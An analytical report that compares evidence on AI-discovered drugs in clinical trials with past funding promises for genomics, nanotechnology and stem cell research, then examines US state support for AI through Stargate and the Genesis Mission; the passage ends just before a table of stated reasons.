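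There seems to be no dependable count by phase of AI-discovered drugs in trials at the end of 2026, and the reliable totals are older. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in Phases I and II. IntuitionLabs puts that at about 1 per cent of all drugs in clinical development, and AI had found the target for only 24 drugs. Live in the Future (2026) repeats a much larger estimate of more than 173 programmes, with 15 to 20 due to enter Phase III during 2026, but the estimate comes from a blog.

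The most important trial result so far comes from rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, a small early test of benefit. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to patients.

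But only 18 patients received the highest dose, and *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that only 12 of them completed the course. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, a standard treatment for the disease. The trial is good evidence that an AI-chosen target deserves a larger test, but it was too small and too short to show that the drug works. Other drugs for the same disease have failed at the next stage. In 2021, the sponsor of a pill called ziritaxestat ended a pair of year-long trials early, after they had enrolled 1,306 patients.

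The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. Given the registry's date, four years looks more realistic than three.

Several AI drug projects have also failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. Exscientia dropped a cancer drug, and BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Schrödinger, known for its chemistry software, halted one drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Most experimental drugs fail, so these cases mean little without a comparison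 with drugs developed without AI.

### Success rates against the industry average

Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the best-known comparison of AI-discovered molecules with other drugs in 2024. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase I trials and 21 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That is a success rate of 88 per cent, compared with a historical 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase II, the AI-discovered molecules succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, a rate similar to that of other drugs.

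Even the Phase I advantage is uncertain. It would look much smaller compared with the FDA's figure of 70 per cent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that the companies supplied much of the data themselves and use the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

A newer comparison broadly supports this picture. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled programmes had a 75 per cent Phase I success rate over the latest three years, substantially higher than the rate similar companies achieved without AI. In Phase II the two groups' success rates were about the same, and too few drugs had completed Phase III to compare. The AI group was again small, but IQVIA had checked that each programme used AI. Success rates across the industry did not change.

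This is probably because the two phases test different things. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether researchers have understood the disease. Some of the Phase I advantage may also arise because most AI programmes have cautiously chosen familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely.

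Multiplying the FDA's three pass rates, using 27.5 per cent for Phase III, gives a drug entering Phase I about a 6 per cent chance of passing all three phases. (A more common estimate is about 10 per cent.) AI has so far improved Phase I, where improvement adds least. Raising the Phase I rate from 70 to 85 per cent would lift the overall chance only to about 8 per cent, while doubling the Phase II rate would lift it to about 13 per cent.

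### A drug that enters trials in January 2027

If a company gives a new drug to its first volunteers on 1 January 2027 and development takes 10 years, IQVIA's median, the drug would win approval in January 2037. That is about two months after Amodei's deadline for the four diseases, which falls around 10 November 2036. Half of drugs take longer than the median.

| Assumed time from first human trial to approval | Approval date | Latest start that meets the deadline |
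|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2025 figure) | January 2037 | November 2026 |
| 8.9 years (2024 figure) | November 2035 | December 2027 |
| 6 years 8 months (one third faster) | September 2033 | March 2030 |
| 5 years (twice as fast) | January 2032 | November 2031 |
| 4 years (approval on early measures) | January 2031 | November 2032 |

With the 2024 figure, the drug would arrive almost a year early, so the two-month miss means little. The last column is more informative because it shows that, at the 2025 pace, a typical drug would have needed to be in human trials already when Amodei spoke to arrive on time. Any drug that AI invents in 2028 would arrive too late unless trials speed up.

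The drug will also probably fail. It has a 6 to 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful drug has about an even chance of taking no more than 10 years, so its chance of approval by the deadline is roughly 3 to 5 per cent. For cancer drugs, which do worse, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases and a less than 5 per cent chance of getting through them. A cancer drug that started trials in January 2027 and took the average time would finish them around October 2037 and would still need the regulator's approval.

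Optimists would change several of these assumptions, beginning with the length of trials. According to FDA guidance, the three phases last at most six or seven years, so regulatory review and gaps between trials probably take up a good part of the 10 years. Better planning could shorten those gaps. More effective drugs would also shorten trials, because recruitment is one of the slowest parts and a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, other things being equal. Zasocitinib shows that faster development is possible, since Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 and the FDA's decision is due about seven years later. But doctors can see whether skin has cleared after 16 weeks, while finding out whether a drug prevents dementia takes years.

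Surrogate measures could shorten that wait. These are early signs that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as a shrinking tumour in place of longer survival. Regulators sometimes approve drugs on this basis, through accelerated approval. The table's four-year row allows one year for Phase I, two for Phase II, and one for gaps and review. The drawback is that some drugs approved this way will later turn out not to help.

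A third change is to test many more candidates. If 50 drugs each had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95 per cent. But their chances are not independent, because drugs that rely on the same mistaken theory of Alzheimer's would probably all fail. The extra trials would also compete with other trials for patients, and IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) attributes the slower recruitment in 2025 largely to the volume of cancer trials. Even a success would mean only one approved drug, which is far from ending a disease.

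### Whether biology or AI sets the pace

Some people argue that biology and clinical trials, rather than a shortage of intelligence, set the pace of drug development. They can hold this view while accepting every claim about what AI can do. ProMarket makes an economic case that trials and failed drugs account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new medicine, and that AI has barely changed either. Greater intelligence can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year. The missing knowledge is mostly about what happens in sick people over time, and researchers have to collect it from patients. Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, argues that the main problems are choosing the right targets and predicting which compounds will harm people, and that AI has largely not solved them.

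Optimists reply that these success rates describe old technology and are a poor guide to what the AI of 2026 can do. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and most of the drugs in the Boston Consulting Group comparison were in trials by 2023. Progress in research can also compound, because better models of disease lead to better drug targets, and each trial produces data that improve the next model. Many confident claims about what AI could not do have turned out wrong, usually because progress was faster than sceptics expected, so sceptics who have repeatedly made that mistake should hesitate to claim that biology will be different.

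The 2036 deadline looks very unlikely to be met, although the optimists' point about old technology seems to me a good reason to doubt forecasts. Even if AI began to choose much better targets tomorrow, doctors would still need to test the resulting drugs, and according to the table they would have to start within a few years. The record of failed scepticism also comes mainly from tasks that a model could complete by itself on a computer, so it is weaker evidence about tasks that involve waiting to see whether patients get better. The broader claim that AI will greatly speed up medicine remains open.

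### What to look for by 2030

At the current pace of drug development, a drug that enters trials in 2027 would still be years from approval in 2030, so the number of cures approved by then will not settle whether the promise is being kept.

Phase II results will be available sooner, and they bear more directly on the dispute. If drugs that companies design with AI models from 2026 or later succeed in Phase II much more often than the usual 40 per cent, across a hundred or more trials, then AI has probably begun to improve the understanding of disease. If they still do no better than other drugs, the sceptics' explanation will look much stronger, because the results can no longer be blamed on old technology. For a fair test, someone independent of the companies should decide in advance which drugs count as AI-designed.

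If the optimists are right, the time from first trial to approval should also fall well below the 8.9 years of 2024 and keep falling. If it stays between 9 and 10 years while the number of AI-designed candidates multiplies, trials are limiting how quickly new drugs are approved. Rentosertib's Phase III result, if it arrives on schedule, will show whether one target chosen by AI leads to a useful drug. A clear success would be stronger evidence for the optimists' view than a failure would be against it, since most drugs fail anyway.

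The best early sign of whether the promise about the four diseases will be kept is which treatments are in human trials by March 2030. Even if development becomes a third faster, treatments capable of ending those diseases would have to be in trials by then.

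## How did genomics, nanotechnology and stem cell research win public money?

The Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all of human DNA, is one of the best-documented cases of a government funding a technology partly because scientists promised it would transform medicine. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative and California's stem cell institute won their money in similar ways. The genome project's record is much like AI's so far. Its scientists met their technical targets early, but most of the cures they had linked to it came late or have not come.

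### The Human Genome Project

Scientists conceived the Human Genome Project and had to persuade Congress to fund it. By the 1988 financial year, both the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, had budget lines for genome research. In *The Human Genome Project*, an account based largely on interviews with the decision-makers, Cook-Deegan notes that the scientists had no patient lobby to help them make their case. Cook-Deegan expected Congress to hold them to their early promises more strictly than it held other medical researchers.

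Their medical argument was that a full map of human DNA would make disease genes much easier to find. Researchers had found the approximate location of the Huntington's disease gene in 1983, but took another decade to identify the gene itself. By 1999 the claim had grown. In the lecture *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999), the geneticist then leading the project, said the sequence would "dramatically accelerate" new ways to diagnose, prevent and treat common illnesses such as diabetes, heart disease, schizophrenia and cancer.

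The project attracted support for reasons besides cures. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, championed it partly because it would bring new work to his state's national laboratories, which designed nuclear weapons. Support in Congress could be fierce. In *On Capitol Hill*, Mervis describes a supposedly routine hearing at which a prominent senator attacked a critic of the project.

Planners estimated a cost of $3 billion over 15 years. The project finished in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget.

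The most extravagant promises came after Congress had supplied most of this money, so they cannot explain why it did. When President Bill Clinton announced a first draft of the genome on 26 June 2000, he predicted that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via Satellite)*, 2000). He said it was conceivable that his audience's grandchildren would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Craig Venter, whose company Celera had produced a rival draft, said there was at least the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". Both men went on to ask for continued public investment in research, which these promises could help to win.

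### A promise to study the ethics

James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, took charge of the NIH's share of the Human Genome Project in October 1988. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, a reporter's question at a press conference prompted him to set aside 3 to 5 per cent of the budget for ethics. This became the project's best-known safety commitment and created ELSI, research on the ethical, legal and social implications of a science, paid for from that science's own budget. On a $3 billion project, 3 to 5 per cent would be $90 million to $150 million.

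Watson later told the Academy of Achievement that he had made the announcement "without thinking" and that nobody had forced him. *A New Social Contract*, a chapter of Cook-Deegan's later book *The Gene Wars*, confirms that he consulted nobody at the NIH, but it also describes growing worry in Congress. An adviser to Orrin Hatch, the senior Republican on the committee that oversaw the NIH, feared that genome research would lead to more prenatal diagnosis and abortion, and warned that the programme would be in jeopardy unless ethics received explicit attention. Senator Barbara Mikulski worried that "go-go" science would run ahead of policy.

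These conversations were mostly private and had little influence on the agencies' planning until late 1989, so Watson was probably not responding to a particular threat. But he had offered Congress something several members already wanted, while the project needed new money every year.

The NIH did not at first know how to spend the ethics money. Its first call for proposals asked five very general questions, and it funded ten conferences in the first year. Then David Obey, a congressman with influence over the budget, told Watson that genome research might best wait until genetic information was better protected. Obey had Congress instruct the NIH to develop policies against the misuse of genetic tests. The ethics programme helped to reassure Congress, but it also gave a sceptical politician a commitment he could hold the NIH to.

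By the June 2000 ceremony, the speakers were presenting protection from genetic discrimination as a condition of the cures. Venter cited a poll in which 46 per cent of Americans expected the project's impact to be negative, and said new laws against such discrimination were critical to gaining the full medical benefits. In 2008, Congress passed a law that covered health insurance and employment.

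### What became of the genome predictions

Collins gave dates, so his forecasts are easier to check than Clinton's or Venter's. He published many of them with the geneticist Victor McKusick in a medical journal in February 2001, in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins and McKusick 2001). A longer version, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, appeared as *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*.

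The outcomes in the table come mainly from GEN, a trade magazine that asked specialists to judge the forecasts after 20 years, and from Joyner and Paneth (2019), two physicians who judged the project's medical promises much more harshly. Collins himself gave the number of predictive tests in 2010, as summarised in *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians*.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
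|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Tests for about a dozen conditions |
| Successful gene therapy for a few conditions | 2010 | US approvals for a rare blindness in 2017 and a muscle-wasting disease in 2019 |
| Routine testing of how patients will respond to many drugs | 2020 | Still relatively rare |
| A molecular profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Common in some cancers, far from universal |
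| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Little progress in common diseases |
| A complete genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | One company claimed this in 2014 |

The forecast about technology came true 16 years early, while those about patients came true late or only in part, mainly because common diseases turned out to be genetically far more complicated than Collins and his colleagues had hoped. They expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. In 2007 a large British study compared people who had one of seven common diseases with healthy people, and found 24 places in the genome where a difference was linked to disease. But Sturdy (2025) recounts in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* that each difference changed a person's risk so little that it was of limited use to a doctor. Researchers have since linked hundreds of variants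 to each of several common diseases, but these still explain only a small part of who falls ill.

The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US government's public health agency, replied to Collins's 1999 lecture. It called his picture of medicine in 2010 optimistic and said there was little investment in the kind of studies his predictions would require.

In *Deflating the genomic bubble*, published in *Science*, Evans, Meslin and colleagues (2011) argued that the promises made for genomics were exaggerated. A genetic test might tell someone that their lifetime risk of Crohn's disease is 1 in 500 rather than the usual 1 in 1,000, but neither they nor their doctor could do much with the information. There was also little evidence that people change their diet or exercise more after learning of a genetic risk. Evans and colleagues blamed the exaggeration on researchers who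 gain money and fame from it, on commercial pressure, on the press, and on governments that treat medical research mainly as a source of economic growth. They still expected genomics to bring great benefits, but over decades.

Joyner and Paneth went further and found no effect of the project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. This is a hard test to pass, because treatments for rare diseases help too few people to change a national average, and obesity or drug overdoses could hide a modest gain. But Clinton had promised a revolution in the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", and a change that large ought to show up in national figures.

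Credit for progress against cancer is hard to assign. According to *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population* (Cooper and Paneth, 2020), the US cancer death rate fell by over 30 per cent in 25 years, and the most important cause was a decline in smoking. More than 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year. Imatinib, the leukaemia drug that became the standard example of genetic medicine, came out in 2001, but it targets a chromosome fault that scientists had known about for decades.

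The clearest gains for patients have been in diagnosis. A British study of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders found a genetic cause for about 40 per cent of them. This ended years of uncertainty for many families, though Sturdy adds that better treatment for most rare diseases remains a hope. Reading a genome cost around $100 million in 2001, and by 2020 one manufacturer was offering to do it for $100.

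When the dates passed, supporters set new ones. In 2010 Collins told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years". He complained to Big Think about a wave of cynicism and said he hoped he had never promised that the genome would overturn medicine within a year or two. That is a fair defence against the charge that he promised instant results, but it does not cover his forecasts for 2010 and 2020. *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) then described how medicine would be transformed over the following decade.

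*Contested futures* reports that US experts also began to prefer "precision medicine" to "personalized medicine" around 2011, because the old name suggested that every patient would get a different treatment. The British government narrowed the promise itself in its £100 million plan of 2012 to sequence 100,000 genomes, which focused on cancer and rare diseases and hardly mentioned common diseases.

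### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices with features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In June 1999 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, urged a committee of the US House of Representatives to support a national programme. Smalley, who had cancer and had lost his hair to chemotherapy, said he was confident that nanoscale drugs would make such blunt treatment unnecessary within 20 years. When President Clinton announced a national initiative in January 2000, he spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of detecting tumours only a few cells in size. He said some of the goals might take 20 years or more.

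Officials also made an economic promise, which became the most quoted of all. In 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2015. They added up estimates for whole industries, and several of those estimates came from companies or business researchers. New materials would account for $340 billion, semiconductors for $300 billion, medicines for $180 billion, chemical plants for $100 billion and aerospace for $70 billion. The medicines figure assumed that about half of all drug production would depend on nanotechnology.

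The total therefore included the full value of all products that might use nanotechnology, which is much larger than the value nanotechnology might add to them. If a car has a scratch-resistant nanoscale coating, this method can count the price of the whole car. In 2004, for example, the consultancy Lux Research predicted that sales of goods containing nanotechnology would reach $2.6 trillion by 2014, but that only about $13 billion of this, or half of one per cent, would come from basic nanomaterials.

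The federal government spent $464 million on the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, its first year. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Annual spending reached $1.9 billion in 2010, fell to around $1.5 billion in the mid-2010s and later recovered to about $2 billion.

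The initiative included a commitment on ethics from the start. Roco and Bainbridge published the trillion-dollar forecast in a report on nanotechnology's implications for society. Borup and Konrad observed in 2004 that risks had played only a minor part in expectations of the field, but that this was beginning to change. By 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, wanted a moratorium on making nanomaterials. The 2003 Act required research into ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. Unlike Watson, Congress did not reserve a fixed share of the budget for this work, and safety research received only a few per cent of the money in the early years.

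The market forecast came true by its own method of counting. Lux later estimated that sales of products containing nanotechnology passed a trillion dollars in about 2013. But the world's chip makers alone sold about $300 billion of semiconductors that year. They had been shrinking transistors for decades and would have gone below 100 nanometres without a national initiative. The forecast was so broad that it could hardly fail, so its success is poor evidence that the public money was well spent.

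Smalley's promise is easier to judge, because ordinary chemotherapy was still a standard treatment for many cancers in 2019. Nanotechnology's most important medical success has been in the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which used tiny particles of fat to carry their genetic material into cells. Nobody was advertising this in 2000. Research on such particles began long before the initiative, which therefore deserves only part of the credit.

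### California's stem cell bond

California voters decided directly whether to pay for stem cell research. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and in the early 2000s scientists hoped to use them to replace tissue lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. Obtaining them meant destroying human embryos, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed.

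Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had type 1 diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71, a California programme to fund stem cell research. The measure's full name included the word "cures". The campaign's advertisements featured the actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed. The campaign also published an economic analysis predicting that the state would gain at least $6.4 billion from new tax revenue, royalties and lower health costs.

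In November 2004, 59 per cent of California voters approved $3 billion in stem cell research bonds, which would cost about $6 billion to repay with interest. John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, won 54 per cent of the state's vote that day, so opposition to Bush can't fully explain the result. A Republican governor's endorsement and a campaign that heavily outspent its opponents must have helped.

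The measure's ethical safeguards were partly binding. It banned spending the money on reproductive cloning and set up a committee to write rules on consent and on payments to egg donors. But it barred the state legislature from amending it for three years, and many members of the new institute's board came from universities and patient groups that stood to benefit from its grants. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, praised much of the institute's work but recommended changes to reduce these conflicts of interest.

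By 2020 the institute had helped to build a dozen research centres and had funded more than 60 clinical trials. One of its best results was a gene therapy that, in American and British trials, restored immunity in 48 of 50 children born without a working immune system. The therapy uses the patient's own blood stem cells, which Bush's restrictions had never covered. No treatment made from embryonic stem cells had won approval in the United States. In 2011 the institute lent $25 million to Geron, which ran the first trial of such a treatment for spinal injury. Geron abandoned the trial six months later. Royalties had brought the state a tiny fraction of what the campaign had predicted.

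Klein nevertheless asked voters for another $5.5 billion in Proposition 14, and in November 2020 they agreed, by 51 per cent to 49. The federal restrictions had ended in 2009, so the original reason for a state programme no longer applied. The new campaign could point to patients who had recovered, and the proposition reserved $1.5 billion for brain diseases such as Alzheimer's. The institute had nearly run out of money for new grants, which gave universities and patient groups a strong reason to campaign, and organised opposition was weak. The much narrower margin suggests that the promise of cures had become less persuasive, but the vote also came during a recession, when borrowing was harder to defend.

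### Broad labels and useful ethics

Broad labels helped all three programmes win supporters. Collins and his co-authors wrote that "virtually every human ailment, except perhaps trauma, has some genetic basis", so nearly every patient group had a reason to support genomics. The term "nanotechnology" covered several existing sciences. Campaigners for stem cell funding in California talked about embryonic cells, but the resulting institute could also fund research on adult ones.

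A broad label is just as useful after the money arrives, because supporters can count any success under it. California's gene therapy for children is a real achievement, but it is little evidence that embryonic cells will repair a damaged spine.

These promises were hard to oppose because they concerned patients, though patients themselves were not always convinced. Brown describes a discussion group of people with Parkinson's disease who had repeatedly read about breakthroughs and then heard nothing more about them. One man wanted researchers to make no general announcement until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. That rule would have prevented all three programmes from promising cures when they asked for money.

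Ethics research was meant for a different audience, the people who feared the science would succeed. Some critics concluded that it bought off the opposition. In *Through the Lens of the Sequence* (2001), Ellen Wright Clayton, a professor of law and paediatrics, conceded that it is hard to criticise your own funder, but replied that plenty of people were still attacking genomics, such as the activist Jeremy Rifkin. This does not fully answer the objection, since Rifkin did not depend on the programme's grants. Her better evidence is that federally funded scholars documented real problems with genetic privacy and discrimination.

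The political theorist Langdon Winner raised the same worry about nanotechnology in 2003, when he advised a House committee against passing a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He thought paid ethicists would grow too comfortable with the field, and suggested involving ordinary citizens. The final Act provided for citizens' panels, but gave neither the panels nor the ethicists power to stop a project.

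### Did the overstatement pay for itself?

Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin argued in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004) that biotechnology was developing slowly and gradually, like most earlier technologies. Spending on drug research had risen steeply without a matching rise in new drugs. They warned that governments were basing policy on a revolution that was not happening.

Later figures are consistent with their view. *The clinical trials puzzle* counts 768 new drugs that entered trials during the years of the Human Genome Project, but only 339 between 2011 and 2020. Three-quarters of the later group acted on proteins that earlier drugs had targeted. The comparison shows that a large increase in genetic data did not produce a large increase in new kinds of drugs. It does not show that genomics failed, because many things affect how many drugs companies test.

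Defenders of the project reply that it paid for tools that nearly all of biology now uses. Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017), in *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, credit it with enabling many methods for measuring genes, proteins and other molecules in bulk. Brown adds that promoters almost have to exaggerate, because they compete for money with others who do the same.

The tools' value does not prove that exaggeration was necessary to fund them. Congress began paying for the Human Genome Project more than a decade before anyone at the White House spoke of ending cancer deaths. The project's central promise, a complete sequence by 2005 for $3 billion, was concrete and proved accurate. That promise might have been enough, at least when staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories also wanted the work. California is a stronger case for those who defend the exaggeration,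 since it is hard to imagine voters borrowing $3 billion just for better laboratories.

The defence also leaves out other ways the money could have been spent. Evans and colleagues pointed out that the US government spent far more on genomics than on learning how to change behaviours such as smoking and overeating, which cause much of the early death in rich countries. Sturdy (2017) argues in *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise* that the promises steered research towards expensive new treatments and away from prevention that nobody can sell.

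Sturdy's later history also casts doubt on how much the promised cures mattered to governments. In Britain, much of the push to bring genomics into the health service came from the ministry for trade and industry and its successor, which wanted jobs and investment. Ministers could keep supporting genomics after the medical promise had shrunk because the economic promise remained. Governments are therefore unlikely to stop supporting a technology because of medical disappointment alone if they also value it for economic growth.

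## How have promises about AI been turned into state support?

Two American programmes show how governments have supported AI since 2025. Stargate is a private plan to build data centres, and the US government offered to help it with electricity, permits and land. The Genesis Mission is a public programme to use AI in scientific research. Company leaders and officials have promised cures in connection with both, but their launch documents mostly give other reasons for the programmes.

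### The Stargate launch

At the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Donald Trump introduced Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. They announced Stargate, a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI.

According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump began by promising more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". He then called China a competitor, said he wanted the technology to stay in the United States, and offered to use emergency declarations so that the companies could generate their own electricity. Ellison spoke next and said AI could use health records to guide doctors who treat cancer and other diseases. Altman opened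 by talking about jobs, a new industry and building AGI in America.

Altman mentioned disease only after Trump asked him how AI would help against cancer and other illnesses. He replied that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate", and named cancer and heart disease. Ellison then described a blood test that would find cancers early and a personal vaccine that robots could make in about 48 hours. The 48 hours covered making the vaccine, not testing it, but a listener could easily have thought he meant a cure in two days.

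Trump had therefore offered his help before Altman promised any cures. Trump said he had heard "so many positive things" about AI and medical research, so he already knew about the promised medical benefits, and they may have influenced him. But when he explained why the government should help, he talked about electricity, investment and China. His question to Altman looks more like an attempt to get a popular benefit mentioned on camera than a request for information.

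The companies' written statement, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), lists American leadership in AI, national security, hundreds of thousands of jobs and the return of industry. It ends with a general hope that AI will "elevate humanity" and does not mention disease.

The money for Stargate was private. Nolan (2025) reported in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* that the partners would invest $100 billion at first and expected to add $400 billion over four years. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

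It is hard to tell how much difference the government's help made. Son told Trump that the partners would not have gone ahead if he had lost the election, and Ellison said the project would have been impossible without him. But businessmen's praise of a president in his presence is poor evidence of his importance. Ellison also said that ten buildings were already under construction in Texas, and PBS pointed out that the project dated back to 2024, so the government may only have sped up a project that was going ahead anyway.

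The day before the launch, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. In the platform it adopted the previous July, the Republican Party had promised to revoke the order, according to Just Security's *Trump’s Announcement of the Stargate AI Infrastructure Project*. The timing therefore does not show that Stargate, or its promised cures, caused the revocation.

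### Federal land and electricity

At the launch, a reporter asked Trump whether he would cancel another of Biden's orders, which opened federal land to data centres. Trump said he would not, because it sounded like something he would like. He revoked it on 23 July 2025, but kept the offer of land in a new order and added to it.

The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers data centres and the power plants, chips and equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it needs more than 100 megawatts of extra electricity. Trump told the Commerce Department to offer these projects financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what they produce. He also told agencies to speed up environmental permits. If federal aid covers less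 than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid alone does not trigger a federal environmental review.

The Department of Energy has since begun to offer its own land. In March 2026 it announced that a SoftBank company planned a 10-gigawatt data centre at a federal site in Ohio. The data centre would use about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* promises lower electricity costs, thousands of jobs and stronger national security. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre in South Carolina. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) cites energy costs and the global AI race, and notes that the lease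 is not yet final.

Officials present cheap electricity as a benefit of these projects, but they are probably also responding to opposition to data centres. Just Security noted in 2025 that some communities were already resisting data centres because of the electricity and water they use. Officials in Ohio promised that the new power would come at no cost to American families, which mainly reassures people who fear higher bills.

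### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Energy Department to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models on the data and to have AI agents test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

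The mission's best-known aim, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, appears in the Department of Energy's press release *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) but not in the order. Neither document defines scientific productivity. The order requires a yearly report on results such as publications and prototypes, but AI can increase the number of publications without increasing useful discoveries. Unless officials choose a measure in advance, nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether they have kept this promise.

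The Genesis Mission began without its own budget. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that a president cannot create new funding by executive order. They point to $150 million that Congress had already given the Energy Department for related work on AI models. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, and that the money went largely to its own laboratories.

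A much larger sum followed in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions of research awards, data, facilities and new funding opportunities from more than 15 agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from agencies such as the National Science Foundation and NASA. He also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

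The American Institute of Physics gives a partial breakdown. The Energy Department put more than $250 million from its budget into research awards. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and more than $1.3 billion after that. If all of that money counts towards the $5 billion, the department is supplying about 30 per cent of it. Companies and other partners promised a further $800 million, some of it in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI use and cloud credits. Such gifts help researchers, but they also get public laboratories used to a company's products.

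By November 2026, the Genesis Mission's partners had promised $2.5 billion, but Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, said "we are limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress had not passed a budget for 2027, and the temporary one was due to run out on 11 December.

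This partly fits van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. Officials made a general promise, turned it into a list of challenges, and a year later asked for more money because the promise was so large. The White House had accepted the promise, but Congress was not convinced enough to provide most of the money requested.

Gil also denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). His denial is compatible with what Kratsios told the committee, since Kratsios was speaking about the whole government rather than one office. If agencies pay for Genesis from shrinking budgets, other research will lose money unless the agencies were already planning to spend the same amount on AI. Because Gil has a stake in the answer, comparing each programme's budget before and after July 2026 would provide better evidence than his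 word.

### What the documents give as reasons

The table compares the reasons given in the Stargate statement, the two executive orders and the 18 scientific challenges that the White House announced in July 2026.

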